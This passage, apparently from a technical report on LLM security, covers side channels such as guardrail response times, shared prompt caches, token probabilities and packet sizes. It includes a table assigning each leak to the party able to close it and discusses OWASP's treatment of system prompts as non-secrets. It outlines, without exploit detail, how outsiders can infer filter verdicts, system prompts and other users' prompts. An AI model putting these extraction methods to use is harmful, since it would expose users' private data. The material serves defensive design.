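Wang and colleagues' formula gives the guardrail an extra delay of -0.4 seconds, so it appears to make the service faster. If the builder delays blocks until they take as long as answers, the average rises to 5.1 seconds and the extra delay to +0.1. The service then no longer reveals its verdicts through response times, but it scores half a second worse. Kumar and colleagues likewise count added delay as a loss of usability. That is fair, since users do wait longer, but an evaluation that measures only the delay will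 always score the leaking version higher.

It therefore makes sense for a guardrail's vendor to leave side channels out of the product's scope and for the application's builder to include them in the threat model. The vendor should still publish what the builder needs to know, such as how long checks take, whether rejected texts take less time than accepted ones and whether customers share any memory of earlier requests.

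### Who can close each leak

The table assigns each leak to the party that controls its cause. Two parties must act on some leaks because each controls a different connection or group of users.

| Leak | Who can close it | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection times | Whoever runs the filters | Filter order and delays |
| Blocks that differ from refusals | Application | Status codes, wording and delays |
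| Verdicts that depend on a secret | Whoever builds the filter | The data it holds and who shares its memory |
| Shared prompt caches | Model provider, and the application or relay for its own users | Cache boundaries and identifiers in the prompt |
| Token probabilities | Model provider, and the application for its own users | What the interface returns |
| Packet sizes | Model provider and application, each on its own connection | Padding and grouping |
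| Variable generation speed | Model provider, or the application on its own connection | Decoding method and sending times |
| Contention on shared hardware | Cloud host | Which customers share a memory controller |
| Token lookups in confidential machines | Developer of the software that runs the model | How the software accesses its table |
| Errors and timing in agents | Agent's builder | Error handling and scheduling |

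One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI builds ChatGPT and also runs the models behind it, so it controls nearly everything above the hardware. A company that runs an open model on a rented GPU is its own model provider, so it has to set up cache isolation and padding itself. A company that uses a model through an API controls much less, but still controls the connection to its own users.

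Responsibility is easiest to overlook on this second connection. If a model provider pads its messages, the app's builder may believe the provider has solved the problem, even though the padding ends at the app. Similarly, a provider's cache isolation doesn't protect a relay's customers from one another if the relay sends all their requests through one account.

The party that can close a leak isn't always the one it harms. A shared cache saves the provider money, but if it leaks, it harms the user whose prompt someone else guesses. Users can't see whether an app shares a cache, and few would know to ask. This mismatch may help explain why some providers declined to change anything after researchers warned them about packet sizes. Customers who rent models in bulk have more influence because they can ask for cache boundaries and padding in a contract. An app's end users mostly depend on its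 developer to ask for these protections.

### System prompts as non-secrets

OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover the system prompt, and so neither to treat it as a secret nor to use it as a security control. Users can work out many of an application's rules from its replies, even if they never see the prompt's exact wording. OWASP therefore considers disclosure of the prompt a smaller problem than misuse of it, for example by storing a password in it or relying on it to check permissions.

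One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose system prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If only the model enforces that limit, someone who reads the prompt learns which instruction to get around. If the bank's own software checks every payment, the prompt may leak just as easily through a shared cache or token probabilities, but the leak reveals only a number that the bank could publish in its terms and conditions, and doesn't help anyone get around the limit.

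The advice works well for passwords, keys and permissions, because developers can keep all of them outside the model. It works less well for filter rules. OWASP recommends using a separate system to detect harmful content, which makes the rules harder to read word for word, but a patient outsider can still learn roughly what they forbid from the filter's verdicts.

The advice also doesn't help a company that considers the wording itself valuable. If a competitor copies a system prompt that took months to write, the company loses something even if the prompt contained no passwords. OWASP's advice amounts to accepting that risk, which is realistic given how many ways there are to recover a prompt.

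In the 2026 edition, OWASP broadened the entry and renamed it "Hidden Context Exposure". According to Invicti, it now also covers descriptions of the tools a model can use, policy text that the application retrieves and anything else in the context that the user isn't meant to see. The severity ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the context contains. SecureFlag, a security training company, writes in *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* that attackers may extract, infer or reconstruct the context. "Infer" and "reconstruct" fit cache attacks and language model inversion well, but the wording is SecureFlag's and may not be OWASP's.

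Invicti quotes the new edition as saying that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". This rule is sound for the person using the application, because the developer should give the model only documents that this person may read, so the model can repeat them without exposing anything secret. The rule can't work the same way for other customers and people watching the network, because the context also contains the user's own messages. A patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis has to mention it, and the developer can't remove it from the prompt without making the answer useless. Keeping the diagnosis from everyone else depends on whoever runs the cache, the connection and the server.
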